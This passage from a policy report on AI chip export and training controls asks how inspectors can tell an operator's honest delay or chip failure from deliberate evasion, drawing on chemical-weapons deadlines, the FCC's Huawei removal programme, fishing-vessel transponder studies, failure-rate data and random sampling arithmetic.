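The table also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. A control found only in Nvidia's chips would miss Google's TPUs, for example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

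Older chips also remain useful for years. The think tank IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, although Blackwell chips already provided nearly twice as much total computing power. Earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years.

Older chips' falling share of the world's computing power matters most for rules about the most advanced AI, since developers at the frontier need ever more computing power. It matters much less for a fixed limit on the number of operations in a training run. Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, whatever their share of the world's computing power. Under such a limit, an operator could not justify leaving them unmonitored on the grounds that newer chips had made them insignificant.

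## Late compliance outside AI: chemical weapons, telecoms equipment and ship transponders

Oversight bodies have little experience judging late upgrades to AI chips, but officials in other fields have judged late compliance for decades. When the United States and Russia were about to miss the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, other governments had to decide whether to treat them as cheats. An American regulator is still deciding which network operators deserve more time to remove Chinese equipment. Researchers who track fishing boats face much the same problem as the one posed by a silent chip, because a boat's signal can vanish when reception is poor or when the crew switches it off.

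### The missed deadline for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave countries that owned chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the treaty's detailed rules, which set staged targets for the most dangerous category, including nerve agents and mustard gas. A state had to destroy 1% within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. A state that expected to miss an early target had to ask for more time at least 180 days ahead and still meet the next target on schedule. Other governments could therefore see a programme falling behind years before the final deadline.

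A state that needed more than ten years to destroy its chemical weapons had to apply for an extension at least a year before the deadline. It had to say how much longer it wanted, explain why in detail, and submit a plan for destroying the rest. Any extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012. The OPCW's executive council attached conditions, such as extra verification or specific steps to fix the programme, and the state had to report every 90 days. One country, unnamed in the OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006), got until the end of 2008, while Libya, Russia and the United States got until 2012.

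By the end of 2011 the OPCW had verified the destruction of 51,505 tonnes of chemical weapons, or 72% of what the seven possessor states had declared. In the most dangerous category, the United States had destroyed 90% of its stock, Russia 60% and Libya 54%. About 20,000 tonnes of all kinds remained. Destroying them at the 2011 rate of 6,429 tonnes a year would have taken another three years, but the deadline was four months away.

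The treaty did not allow a second extension. In December 2011 its members instead adopted a decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), on what a state had to do if it was late:

- Submit a plan that named each destruction plant, the amounts it would destroy each year and a completion date.
- Report at every regular meeting of the executive council on its progress and on what it had done about any problems.
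- Invite the council's chair, the OPCW's director-general and representatives of other governments to see the plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

The director-general would report separately, using figures from the OPCW's own inspectors, so that the OPCW would not have to rely on the late states' accounts of their own progress. The members would also review the matter every year. Meetings with members of parliament were a sensible addition, because a parliament's continued funding of destruction plants is better evidence of commitment than a diplomat's statements.

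### Why other governments accepted the delay

The decision noted that the three states would miss the deadline for reasons "unrelated to the commitment" they had made to destroy their weapons. It imposed no penalty, but it did not declare the lateness acceptable. The OPCW's director-general had told members that the American and Russian delays had causes that the treaty's negotiators had not anticipated. According to CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, most governments attributed the delays to technical and economic problems rather than political unwillingness.

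They had good evidence for this view. The late states had declared their weapons, and inspectors had checked the declarations on site, fitting seals during the count that would reveal any removal. The treaty barred a state from moving weapons out of storage except to destroy them. Staff could maintain the weapons under OPCW monitoring, but could not replace the chemical or the shell around it. The late states had also let inspectors watch them destroy most of their weapons, which a state secretly trying to keep its arsenal would have been unlikely to do.

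Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. Its last weapons were in Colorado, where destruction began in 2015, and Kentucky, where it began in 2019, so it destroyed almost nothing from early 2012 until 2015. Visitors could see that it was building the remaining plants, but judged only by the percentage destroyed, it would have seemed to have stopped complying.

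### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. It missed several deadlines for shipping them out of the country, but other states removed and destroyed the declared stock within a few years. Russia and the United States took far longer to finish destroying theirs.

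The more serious doubts were about Syria's declaration. OPCW experts found gaps and inconsistencies in it, and undeclared chemicals in their samples. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, after the declared stock was supposedly gone. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help inspectors find whatever remained.

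A completion rate of 100% means little if the original list is incomplete. An operator could upgrade every chip it has declared, on time and in front of inspectors, while running others it never declared. Inspectors would have to compare the operator's list with manufacturers' sales records before treating the completed upgrades as strong evidence of compliance.

### Chips awaiting an upgrade can keep working

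An AI agreement could handle lateness in much the same way as the OPCW did. Inspectors would count the chips before discussing any extension. The operator would then commit to dates for ordering, receiving and installing the upgrade, and inspectors would check its progress themselves. An operator that had installed nothing could still show a signed order and a delivery date as evidence of progress, much as the United States could show a half-built plant.

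The length of the extensions would be much harder to copy. A shell of nerve agent awaiting destruction in a guarded bunker can leak, but it is of little use to its owner. A chip awaiting an upgrade can keep earning money or training models, so its operator would have a motive to be late even with nothing to hide. If 10,000 chips take 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, they could complete about 60 such runs in five years. Five years is also longer than earlier generations of chips stayed in use for frontier training, so a five-year extension would amount to an exemption.

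Switching the chips off or limiting their connections would make them more like stored weapons, so an inspectorate could wait longer for compliance. Without such a restriction, extensions would have to be short.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Telecoms equipment is more like an AI chip in this respect, because an old router keeps carrying traffic until someone removes it. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the US government pays smaller network operators to remove, replace and dispose of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers it considers a security risk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the programme. Most participants are phone and internet companies, though a few are schools and universities.

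Under the rules, each participant had a year after approval to claim its first payment, and another year from that payment to finish. But Congress had provided only $1.9 billion toward approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). So when the FCC approved the applications in July 2022, it could offer participants only 39.5% of their approved costs.

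Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. On 8 May 2025 the FCC began paying it out and gave participants with up to two million customers another year if they had not finished. Until then, almost any participant could plausibly blame delays on a lack of money, but after that it needed a reason specific to its own project.

The FCC can extend a deadline by up to six months if the participant cannot finish "due to no fault of such recipient". An applicant must identify the obstacle, explain how it caused the delay, describe what it did to reduce the delay, and say how it will meet a new deadline. It must also attach documents where appropriate, such as supplier letters or records of a delayed permit.

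In March 2026 the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) denied two requests for more time. The Waxahachie school district had sent a single sentence blaming a global shortage of computer memory. The shortage was real, but the district did not explain how it affected its own project, what it had tried to do about it, or whether the extra months would be enough. WorldCell, a small company, had cited unspecified "challenges" involving a supplier.

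WorldCell applied again in April, this time naming the servers, network switches and type of memory it could not get and explaining which other work depended on them. The FCC gave it until 31 August. Memory was presumably about as scarce in March as in April, so the main improvement was in the application. Specific claims help because an official can check them with the supplier, but detail alone doesn't show that an applicant is honest.

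### The evidence that participants filed

In a May order, also titled *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC granted WorldCell's request and those of 26 other participants. The table gives some examples.

| Participant | Cause of delay | Evidence | New deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Cellular | The last three pieces of equipment were late | Supplier's emails moving delivery from February to 18 May | 8 November |
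| Northern Michigan University | Steel for three towers was late | Supplier's email; other suppliers had offered even later dates | 8 September |
| Bluesky, in American Samoa | Storms pulled staff away to restore service | Government flood and wind warnings | 8 November |
| TelAlaska | Barges to remote sites run only from about May to September | Statement that it had booked space; construction schedule | 8 November |
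| Hotwire | Some residents could not be reached to let technicians in | Formal declaration and an account of repeated attempts to contact them | 31 October |

Some of this evidence came from outsiders with no obvious reason to help the applicant, such as the government that issued the storm warnings. The evidence of Hotwire's emails and visits was weaker because it came largely from Hotwire itself, although the FCC could have asked residents or building managers to confirm it.

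Shortages caused further delays. Pine Telephone's supplier specified a router that was incompatible with its network, and the replacement was not due until the end of May. Pine then needed another ten weeks to tune the network. One late component can hold up a whole project, so an inspector should ask which tasks actually depend on it. Viaero, a Colorado company, blamed part of its delay on demand for power equipment from AI data centres. Operators upgrading AI chips could face similar competition for parts.

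Two companies, Flat Wireless and SI Wireless, blamed their delays on the FCC, which had put their payments on hold. Both received an extension until November. An oversight body needs records of its own delays as well as the operator's, or it may punish a company for waiting for a decision.

The FCC also considered how much security risk remained. Advantage had already removed all its Chinese equipment and was waiting only for replacements. Viaero had not finished removing its Huawei equipment but promised to do so by the end of 2026. The FCC noted several times in the order that removing the old equipment served the programme's core goal. An AI regulator could apply the same test by giving more time to an operator that had switched off its unverified chips than to one still using them.

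### Repeated extensions and lost equipment

By 15 June 2026, almost four years after the FCC approved the 126 projects in the main group, participants had certified 53 of them (42%) as finished. Participants mentioned supply delays in about 35% of the latest round of 80 progress reports, up from 17% six months earlier. They mentioned labour shortages in about 15%, bad weather in another 15%, and permits or access to sites in 11%.

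The FCC said in May that it expected no further extensions to be necessary, but it granted four more in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gave more time to four participants that had already received extensions in May. NfinityLink's new deadline was the latest, in March 2027. The extended deadline for most other participants passed on 8 November 2026. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next figures are due in mid-December.

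In its first application, in April, NfinityLink blamed late generators and defective equipment. In its second, in August, it added that its new core equipment lacked necessary software support, a supplier had missed another delivery, and the company had suffered a ransomware attack. A dishonest company could keep inventing new problems, but complicated projects also tend to run into one problem after another. The FCC could check most of these claims against orders, delivery records and reports of the attack. It also requires companies with extensions to report quarterly on what they have done about the problem they cited, which makes it harder to switch excuses unnoticed.

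Inspections sometimes revealed more than documents. The May order gave Stealth Communications, which was struggling with permits for underground work in a large city, until November. Three weeks after the order, the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises. The refusal gave the FCC a reason to check Stealth's paperwork more carefully, though it did not prove that the permit problems were invented, and a proposed penalty is not a final finding.

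Another company, Texas 10, certified that it had removed and disposed of all its Chinese equipment when it had lost some of it. It agreed to pay $10,000 in a settlement with the FCC (*Texas 10, LLC*, 2026). The company had not claimed any money for removing or disposing of the lost items and was forthcoming once the FCC asked about them, which suggests poor records rather than fraud. Utah Broadband paid $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed some of its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

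Fines this small would be inadequate for missing AI chips. The FCC mainly wanted the equipment out of American networks, and a lost router is probably no longer connected to one. An export regulator wants to keep chips away from particular users, and one of them could be using a lost chip. At $34,000 each, 300 missing chips would also be worth about $10 million, so a $10,000 penalty would do little to deter an operator from selling them.

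The FCC also had little reason to suspect that participants wanted to keep the Chinese equipment for its own sake, since most apparently wanted a modern network that somebody else would pay for. The funding gap is still a warning for AI rules. If a government requires an expensive retrofit without settling who pays, every operator has a legitimate excuse for delay, and those trying to avoid compliance can use it too.

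### How researchers recognised a deliberate shutdown

Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). Engineers designed AIS to prevent collisions, but satellites can also pick up the signals, so researchers use the signals to follow fishing fleets. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic reasons for a gap in the signals: too many ships transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and a crew that has switched the transponder off.

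Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate the deliberate gaps from the rest. They started with more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019, and kept a gap only if it passed four tests:

1. The ship was more than 50 nautical miles (93 km) from shore. Nearer the coast, crowded waters cause interference, and ships lose contact as they pass from land-based receivers to satellites.
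2. Reception in the area was good enough for satellites to pick up more than ten positions a day from a typical vessel.
3. The gap lasted at least 12 hours. The number of satellites overhead varies too much for shorter gaps to be informative.
4. Receivers had picked up at least 14 positions from that ship in the 12 hours before it went silent.

The last test is particularly useful because a ship with a failing transponder or a weak signal would often send patchy reports before going silent. A half-day gap is harder to explain if the ship was transmitting well until then.

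This left 55,368 suspected shutdowns by 5,269 vessels, more than 40% of the fishing vessels studied. The shutdowns hid between 3.2% and 6% of the time fishing vessels spent in these waters, depending on how much of the very long gaps one counts.

### How often the method was wrong

Welch and colleagues checked the method against labelled examples from exactEarth, another satellite company. The method wrongly flagged 3.72% of the non-deliberate gaps, and 86% of all the gaps it flagged were deliberate. If that 86% rate held for the full results, about 7,750 of the 55,368 suspected shutdowns would be false alarms.

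The method also missed many real shutdowns. Welch and colleagues scored it with a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct, 0.86, with the share of deliberate shutdowns it detects, *R*. The score was 0.739, so

0.739 = (1.25 × 0.86 × *R*) ÷ (0.25 × 0.86 + *R*).

Solving this gives an *R* of about 0.47, so the method caught a little under half of the deliberate shutdowns in the test. This figure is approximate because the score comes from repeated trials. Welch and colleagues chose a measure that favours avoiding false alarms over catching every case.

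Deliberate gaps were thus flagged at about 13 times the rate of accidental ones (47 ÷ 3.72). This likelihood ratio applies to deliberate shutdown, a broader category than illegal fishing. If there was a 5% chance that a gap was deliberate, a flag would raise it to about 40%. The 86% figure is much higher because roughly a third of the gaps in the test must have been deliberate.

That share probably varies from place to place. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributed only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity there to deliberate shutdowns and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it tested a monitoring system on one group of operators and then used it on another.

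### Why crews switched off

The locations of the shutdowns suggest why crews made them. Many were near places where refrigerated cargo ships loiter, often to collect fish from other boats at sea. Such transfers can be legal, but they can also help a crew disguise an illegal catch. Shutdowns also peaked at about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. In more than 96% of the shutdowns next to such a zone, the zone belonged to a foreign country. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its transponder nine times near Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

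Some of this pattern is innocent, because there is good fishing just outside many of these boundaries. Welch and colleagues therefore compared shutdowns with the amount of ordinary fishing nearby, and found more shutdowns around Argentina, Peru and Russia than fishing alone would explain.

Crews also had lawful reasons to switch off their transponders. Tuna boats often did so in waters with many pirates, near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. American trawlers off Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, and they remained visible to the US government through a separate tracking system that they could not legally switch off. American vessels were hidden for a larger share of the time (up to 8%) than Chinese vessels (up to 5%), so time hidden is a poor guide to how much illegal fishing a fleet does.

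In one case, a fishing boat turned off its main transponder but left another one running on its fishing gear. The second signal showed the boat meeting a cargo ship, and the boat's government confirmed that it had transferred fish, which both ships had permission to do. Analysis of the missing signal alone could not have shown what happened during the gap.

### Silent ships and silent chips

Inspectors could apply almost the same test of earlier signals to chips. A chip that answered every ping for a year and then stopped would deserve more attention than one that had always replied erratically. Inspectors could also map how often pings fail in each region, as Welch and colleagues mapped satellite reception. An independent power meter could serve as the equivalent of the transponder on the fishing gear.

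The Alaskan trawler case suggests a way to handle operators with legitimate secrets. An operator that refuses to send data to Nvidia for fear of a leak might still agree to report to a regulator.

Chips should have fewer signal gaps with innocent causes than ships, because they normally stay in one building with a wired connection. But Welch and colleagues wanted a reliable set of examples, so they could discard the gaps that were hardest to interpret. An inspector can't ignore 300 chips that stop sending signals just because their building has a bad connection, since a smuggler who knew that such buildings were exempt would use one. Most ships also reappear, which gives investigators a new position to compare with the last one. A smuggled chip may never send another signal, so inspectors would have to go to the building and look for it.

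## Comparing the cases: which evidence separates delay from evasion

Almost everything an operator can show an inspector could come from either honest delay or evasion. The inspector needs to know how much more likely the evidence is in one case than in the other, and how difficult or expensive it would be to fake. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the earlier cases. Only the fishing-boat researchers measured how often an accidental gap looks like a deliberate one.

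| Evidence | Under honest delay | Under evasion | Cost of faking it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier order placed well before the deadline | Very likely | Fairly likely, as cover | The price of the upgrade, if someone checks with the supplier | Huawei and ZTE removal, where suppliers' emails supported extensions |
| Repair record older than the inspector's question | Likely | Possible with planning | Low if the operator keeps the log, higher if an outside repairer does | The same programme, where one company certified disposal of equipment it had lost |
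| Steady signal, then sudden silence | Unlikely without a shared fault | Likely | Low: an evader can stage earlier glitches | Fishing boats, where deliberate gaps drew flags at 13 times the rate of accidental ones |
| Quick signed reply to a new challenge | Likely if the chip has power and a network | Unlikely without the chip | High: the operator must extract a key | Ping trials, though no operator tried to cheat |
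| Power use matching the declared chips | Likely if they are running | Fairly likely | Low | Treaty proposals only |
| Random inspection that finds every chip | Very likely | Unlikely if many are gone | Low if labels are enough, high if chips must work | Super Micro, where smugglers allegedly used replicas |
| Consent to interim checks | Likely | Less likely, unless the violation is elsewhere | Nothing to promise, a lot to carry out | Chemical weapons, where late states admitted inspectors |

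An operator can cheaply imitate the power use of busy chips. Heaters drawing 300 kilowatts would look much like 300 busy chips on a meter, and the electricity would cost about $22,000 a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Meters are more useful alongside other checks, and Baker and colleagues suggest combining them with signed firmware reports. The chip would have to return these reports quickly and at random times, because an operator could otherwise load the required firmware just before a scheduled check and remove it afterwards.

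Repair records are much more convincing if outsiders can see them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips where five organisations, including Nvidia and the cloud operator, share one monitoring system. An operator there would struggle to invent a fault that none of the others had noticed.

### How many chips fail at once

If chips fail independently of each other, the number out of service at any moment is roughly

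number of chips × yearly fault rate × days to repair ÷ 365.

Published fault rates differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because engineers count different things. The lowest rate comes from Delta, the American supercomputer mentioned earlier, where technicians replaced 0.45% of chips each year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during training on about 32,000 chips at Meta. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about a third of these interruptions, or 3.3% per chip per year if each server holds eight chips. Lablup recorded 13 chip hardware failures in 55 days, equivalent to 17% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM.

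| What engineers counted | Yearly rate | Out of service among 10,000 chips, with 30-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips replaced at Delta | 0.45% | 4 |
| Chip and memory faults at Meta | 3.3% | 27 |
| Chip hardware failures at Lablup's cluster | 17% | 141 |
| Hardware failures at IBM | 24–60% | 200–500 |

300 silent chips would be unremarkable only at IBM's rate. Most faults also take far less than thirty days to fix. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year on 128 second-hand chips. Restarts cleared 50 of them, and the other eight required new hardware, but only one of those involved a failed AI chip. Replacing hardware takes longer than restarting, and *SIGMA* (2025) identifies outside servicing schedules as the main bottleneck. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that recovery from a hardware fault takes three to five days but notes that this may be too low.

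Measuring downtime directly avoids having to guess the repair time. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have an average of 60 to 70 out of service at any moment. With eight chips per server, 70 chips fill about nine servers and 300 fill about 38. If servers fail independently and nine are down on average, the chance of finding 38 or more down at once is less than one in a trillion.

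That calculation holds only for a site like Delta in a normal month. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a cluster of 16,000 chips whose failure rate varied sevenfold, so an inspector should start with the site's own record from before the silence. Separate faults could believably explain 300 chips being out of service if the operator usually has 250 out, but not if it usually has 70.

A shared fault could still explain why many chips stop responding at about the same time. Google Cloud's *Known issues* page lists firmware faults in Nvidia's B200 chips that can interrupt work and stop a standard status tool from responding. One warning sign is a machine running for more than 65 days. An operator that started 300 B200s on the same day and never reset them could lose contact with many of them at about the same time. Salpekar and colleagues also describe a firmware bug that made storage drives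 read-only. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 46% of maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster concerned software and 13% concerned the building or its environment. Either kind of problem could affect many machines together.

The inspector can test a shared explanation. For the B200 fault, the logs should show when each machine started, and a reset should bring it back. If technicians reset ten chips in front of the inspector and all ten respond, the explanation is probably true of those ten, but the operator may have chosen ten it knew were there.

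The pattern of faults can also help, because honest hardware trouble tends to come from the same few machines. At Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. At Meta, 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations came from seven machines. An operator blaming 300 separate faults should be able to show that some of the chips had given trouble before.

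Missing error codes are weak evidence against hardware failure for a single chip but strong evidence for a large group. Ten of Lablup's 13 hardware failures produced a code. One chip produced none before it disappeared from the system, though it had been repairing its own memory for weeks. If 300 chips had separate hardware faults and produced codes at the same rate, about 230 would have produced one. A log with no codes would fit a network fault or an empty rack much better than 300 separate hardware faults.

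### Drawing 30 of the 300

Inspectors can also make random requests during a visit, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes. Suppose they name 30 of the 300, and the operator has in fact sold 30. The chance that the first chip named is still there is 270 in 300. If it is, the chance for the next is 269 in 299, and so on:

270/300 × 269/299 × … × 241/271 ≈ 0.036.

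The operator would therefore have about a 4% chance of producing every chip in the sample. If it had sold half of the 300, the chance would be about one in five billion. But if it had sold only three, it would pass 73% of the time, and inspectors would need to name 189 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Inspectors can check more chips in the same visit by testing every chip in each server they open. A random sample of 30 of the 300 chips would be spread over about 22 eight-chip servers, so testing all the chips in those servers would cover roughly 170.

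Inspectors should sample mainly from the silent group. A sample of 30 from that group would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30 missing chips, compared with about 9% for a sample of 30 from all 10,000 chips. Inspectors should also name a few chips that are reporting normally, since an operator able to fake replies would keep its missing chips out of the silent group.

### What a found chip has to do

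Because serial-number labels can be forged, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests confirming them with a signed report from a powered-on chip.

A cheap computer with a copied key could also sign, so the inspector should set the chip a calculation as well. If the calculation takes a genuine chip one minute at full speed, a substitute with a tenth of the computing power would need ten minutes. As in the warehouse test described earlier, the chips should have no outside connection, and they should all run at once so that nobody can carry one genuine chip from box to box.

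Inspectors also need to know what result a job should give. Salpekar and colleagues describe a version of training that gives identical results every time, which Meta uses to find faulty machines. An inspector could run a short job of this kind on a trusted machine beforehand, then compare the results with those from the machine being inspected.

Honest operators already do something similar. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a machine that answers users' requests counts as repaired only once it completes an ordinary request, and passing a health check is not enough. If the operator blames a failed update, most of the 300 should work again once technicians reinstall the firmware.

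### From silence to a level of suspicion

Suppose the inspector thought, before the chips went silent, there was a 5% chance this operator was diverting chips. The likelihood ratios here are invented, but the method is the one used earlier for a single chip.

In a given year, 40 of every 100 diverting operators might have a large block of chips go silent, compared with 10 of every 100 honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an inspector who had put the probability of diversion at 5% would raise it to 17% after seeing a block go silent. The inspector then asks to see a random sample. If 50 of every 100 diverting operators would refuse, compared with 5 of every 100 honest ones, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability to 68%.

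If the operator instead agrees and produces all 30 working chips, the ratio is about 0.04, because an operator that had sold 30 chips would pass only 4% of the time. The suspicion falls below 1%.

| Suspicion beforehand | After the silence | After silence and a refusal | After silence and a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% | 4% |

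After a refusal, the starting probability of guilt matters a lot. It might be 1% for a long-established cloud company and 20% for a new firm with hidden owners and a sudden increase in chip orders. Two inspectors who agreed on what happened at the site could therefore still disagree about whether the operator was probably guilty. The starting probability hardly matters after a clean sample, which is a good reason to spend money on inspections before arguing about reputations.

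The last column assumes that at least 30 chips are missing. If the operator had sold only three, a clean sample would have a ratio of 0.73, and a suspicion of 17% would fall only to 13%.

### Several signs from one source

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose suspicion of the operator that refused inspection is now 68%, and the operator sends a repair log, an inventory and a signed declaration. An inspector might think each document is three times as likely to come from an honest operator as from a dishonest one. If the documents were independent, together they would reduce the suspicion to 7%. If one manager wrote all three from the same spreadsheet, they would count as about one document and reduce the suspicion only to 41%.

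Treating related evidence as independent can make an honest operator look guilty. A single firewall change could stop a site's ping replies, attestation reports and monitoring data. An inspector who gave each silence a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of evasion and multiplied them would get 64, but the combined ratio should be about 4 because all three silences have the same cause.

Evidence that seems to come from separate sources may all come from one group. In the Super Micro case, the same group allegedly supplied the leases, the replicas and a friendly auditor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. It recommends checking the credentials of everyone present against a list submitted in advance. An inspector could also phone the law firm on a number that did not come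 from the operator.

### Duty, ability and continued use

The cases differ most on whether the operator had a duty to comply, whether it could have complied, and whether it could keep using the equipment in the meantime.

| Case | Was there a duty? | Could the operator have complied? | Could it keep using the equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's monitoring software while optional | No | Usually, within weeks | Yes |
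| FlexHEGs | No | No, because nobody sells one | Yes |
| Megaspeed's unopened boxes | Nvidia asked to see inside | Apparently, within hours | Yes |
| American and Russian chemical weapons | Yes | Not by the 2012 deadline | No, they were in storage under inspection |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Yes, for participants | Often not until the money came | Yes, until removal |
| Fishing-boat transponders | For some vessels | Usually, by leaving them on | Yes |

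A missing control suggests evasion only once operators are required to have it and most similar operators have complied. The length of the delay is less informative. Russia's delay of more than five years in destroying its chemical weapons was less suspicious than Megaspeed's reported refusal to open some boxes.

How long an oversight body can safely wait for a silent chip to be repaired depends partly on whether the chip is still in use. The Chip Security Act makes the same allowance for repair time whether the chip is switched off or still working for a customer. An operator loses money every day that a chip is switched off, but may lose nothing while it is still working.

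The 300 chips could move from one category to another within weeks. On the day an update fails, the operator may have no way to restore their signals. Once the manufacturer releases a corrected version and other sites install it, the operator is choosing to leave the chips without signals if they still send none.

### Rules that depend less on motive

An oversight body can write its rules so that it seldom has to decide why an operator is late.

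Dated milestones are the simplest way to tell delay from evasion. They work best when tied to events outsiders can confirm, such as a paid order, a delivery or the hundredth upgraded server. An operator that misses a milestone faces the next check, whatever its excuse. For older chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest registering them and recalling some for a retrofit. They would set a low threshold for registration, because a register is cheap and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later.

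Limits on use remove the benefit of reporting late. If the 300 chips must stay off until they report again, the operator loses about $430,000 a month in rent. An honest operator may reasonably object that its chips work and only the reporting is broken. Inspectors could then limit the connections between the chips instead. That suits a rule about training, but under an export rule, inspectors would first have to see that the chips were in the building.

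Interim inspections can be modest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that data centres in one US export programme must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An operator whose chips aren't reporting could update its log weekly and admit an inspector at random times to check the log against the chips in the racks.

Automatic escalation means deciding in advance what follows each failure. A timetable for the 300 chips might look like this, though nobody has tested one.

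| Time since the silence | What the operator must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Report it and preserve the devices and logs | Inspectors visit within a week |
| 3 days | Produce 30 randomly chosen chips | Inspectors look for all 300 |
| 30 days | Restore each chip or explain its condition | Silent chips go under seal, switched off |
| 90 days | Replace the remaining chips or scrap them under supervision | The operator can receive no new chips |

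At a site with an average of nine servers down, ordinary failures would set off an alarm set at 20 servers, or 160 chips, in only about one check in 1,000. But a smuggler who took only 80 chips could stay below that threshold. Inspectors would therefore also have to sample small groups of silent chips occasionally, without waiting for an alarm.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for any diverted chip. The oversight body would not need to know whether the holder sold the chip or failed to guard it, and every company in the chain would have a reason to check its buyers. But a company whose chips were stolen would also have a reason to hide the theft. Much lower penalties for companies that report thefts promptly would reduce that temptation.

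### The cost of a wrong decision

An oversight body that acts against an honest operator wastes money and disrupts legitimate work. O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms in location checks as an open research problem for this reason. After a false alarm, an operator may also be slower to report its next fault. If the oversight body fails to act against a guilty operator, 300 chips worth about $10 million are lost.

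A measure is worth taking, on average, when the suspicion is higher than

cost if the operator is honest ÷ (cost if the operator is honest + cost of a missed diversion).

The next table applies this to three measures. The $50,000 for an inspection is a guess, and the other costs are lost rent.

| Measure | Cost if the operator is honest | Suspicion needed if a missed diversion costs $10 million | If it costs $100 million |
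|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a random sample | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Switching off the 300 chips for a month | $430,000 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Switching off all 10,000 for a month | $14 million | 58% | 12% |

With a suspicion of 17% after the silence, the inspector could justify a random sample and a temporary shutdown of the 300 chips at either price, but could justify shutting down the whole site only at the higher price. The formula assumes that the measure would prevent the loss. That is reasonable for an early inspection, which might catch chips before they leave the country. But it greatly overstates the benefit of shutting down the remaining chips, which would mainly put pressure on the operator.

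The harm is probably greater than the chips' price suggests. Three hundred H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the strictest treaty proposal, in a little over three months. They would also be hard to find again. A site housing them would draw about 0.3 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

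A formal finding of evasion needs stronger evidence than a temporary measure does, because the oversight body cannot easily retract a finding. If the body accused every operator that reached 68% suspicion, about one in three accusations would be wrong.
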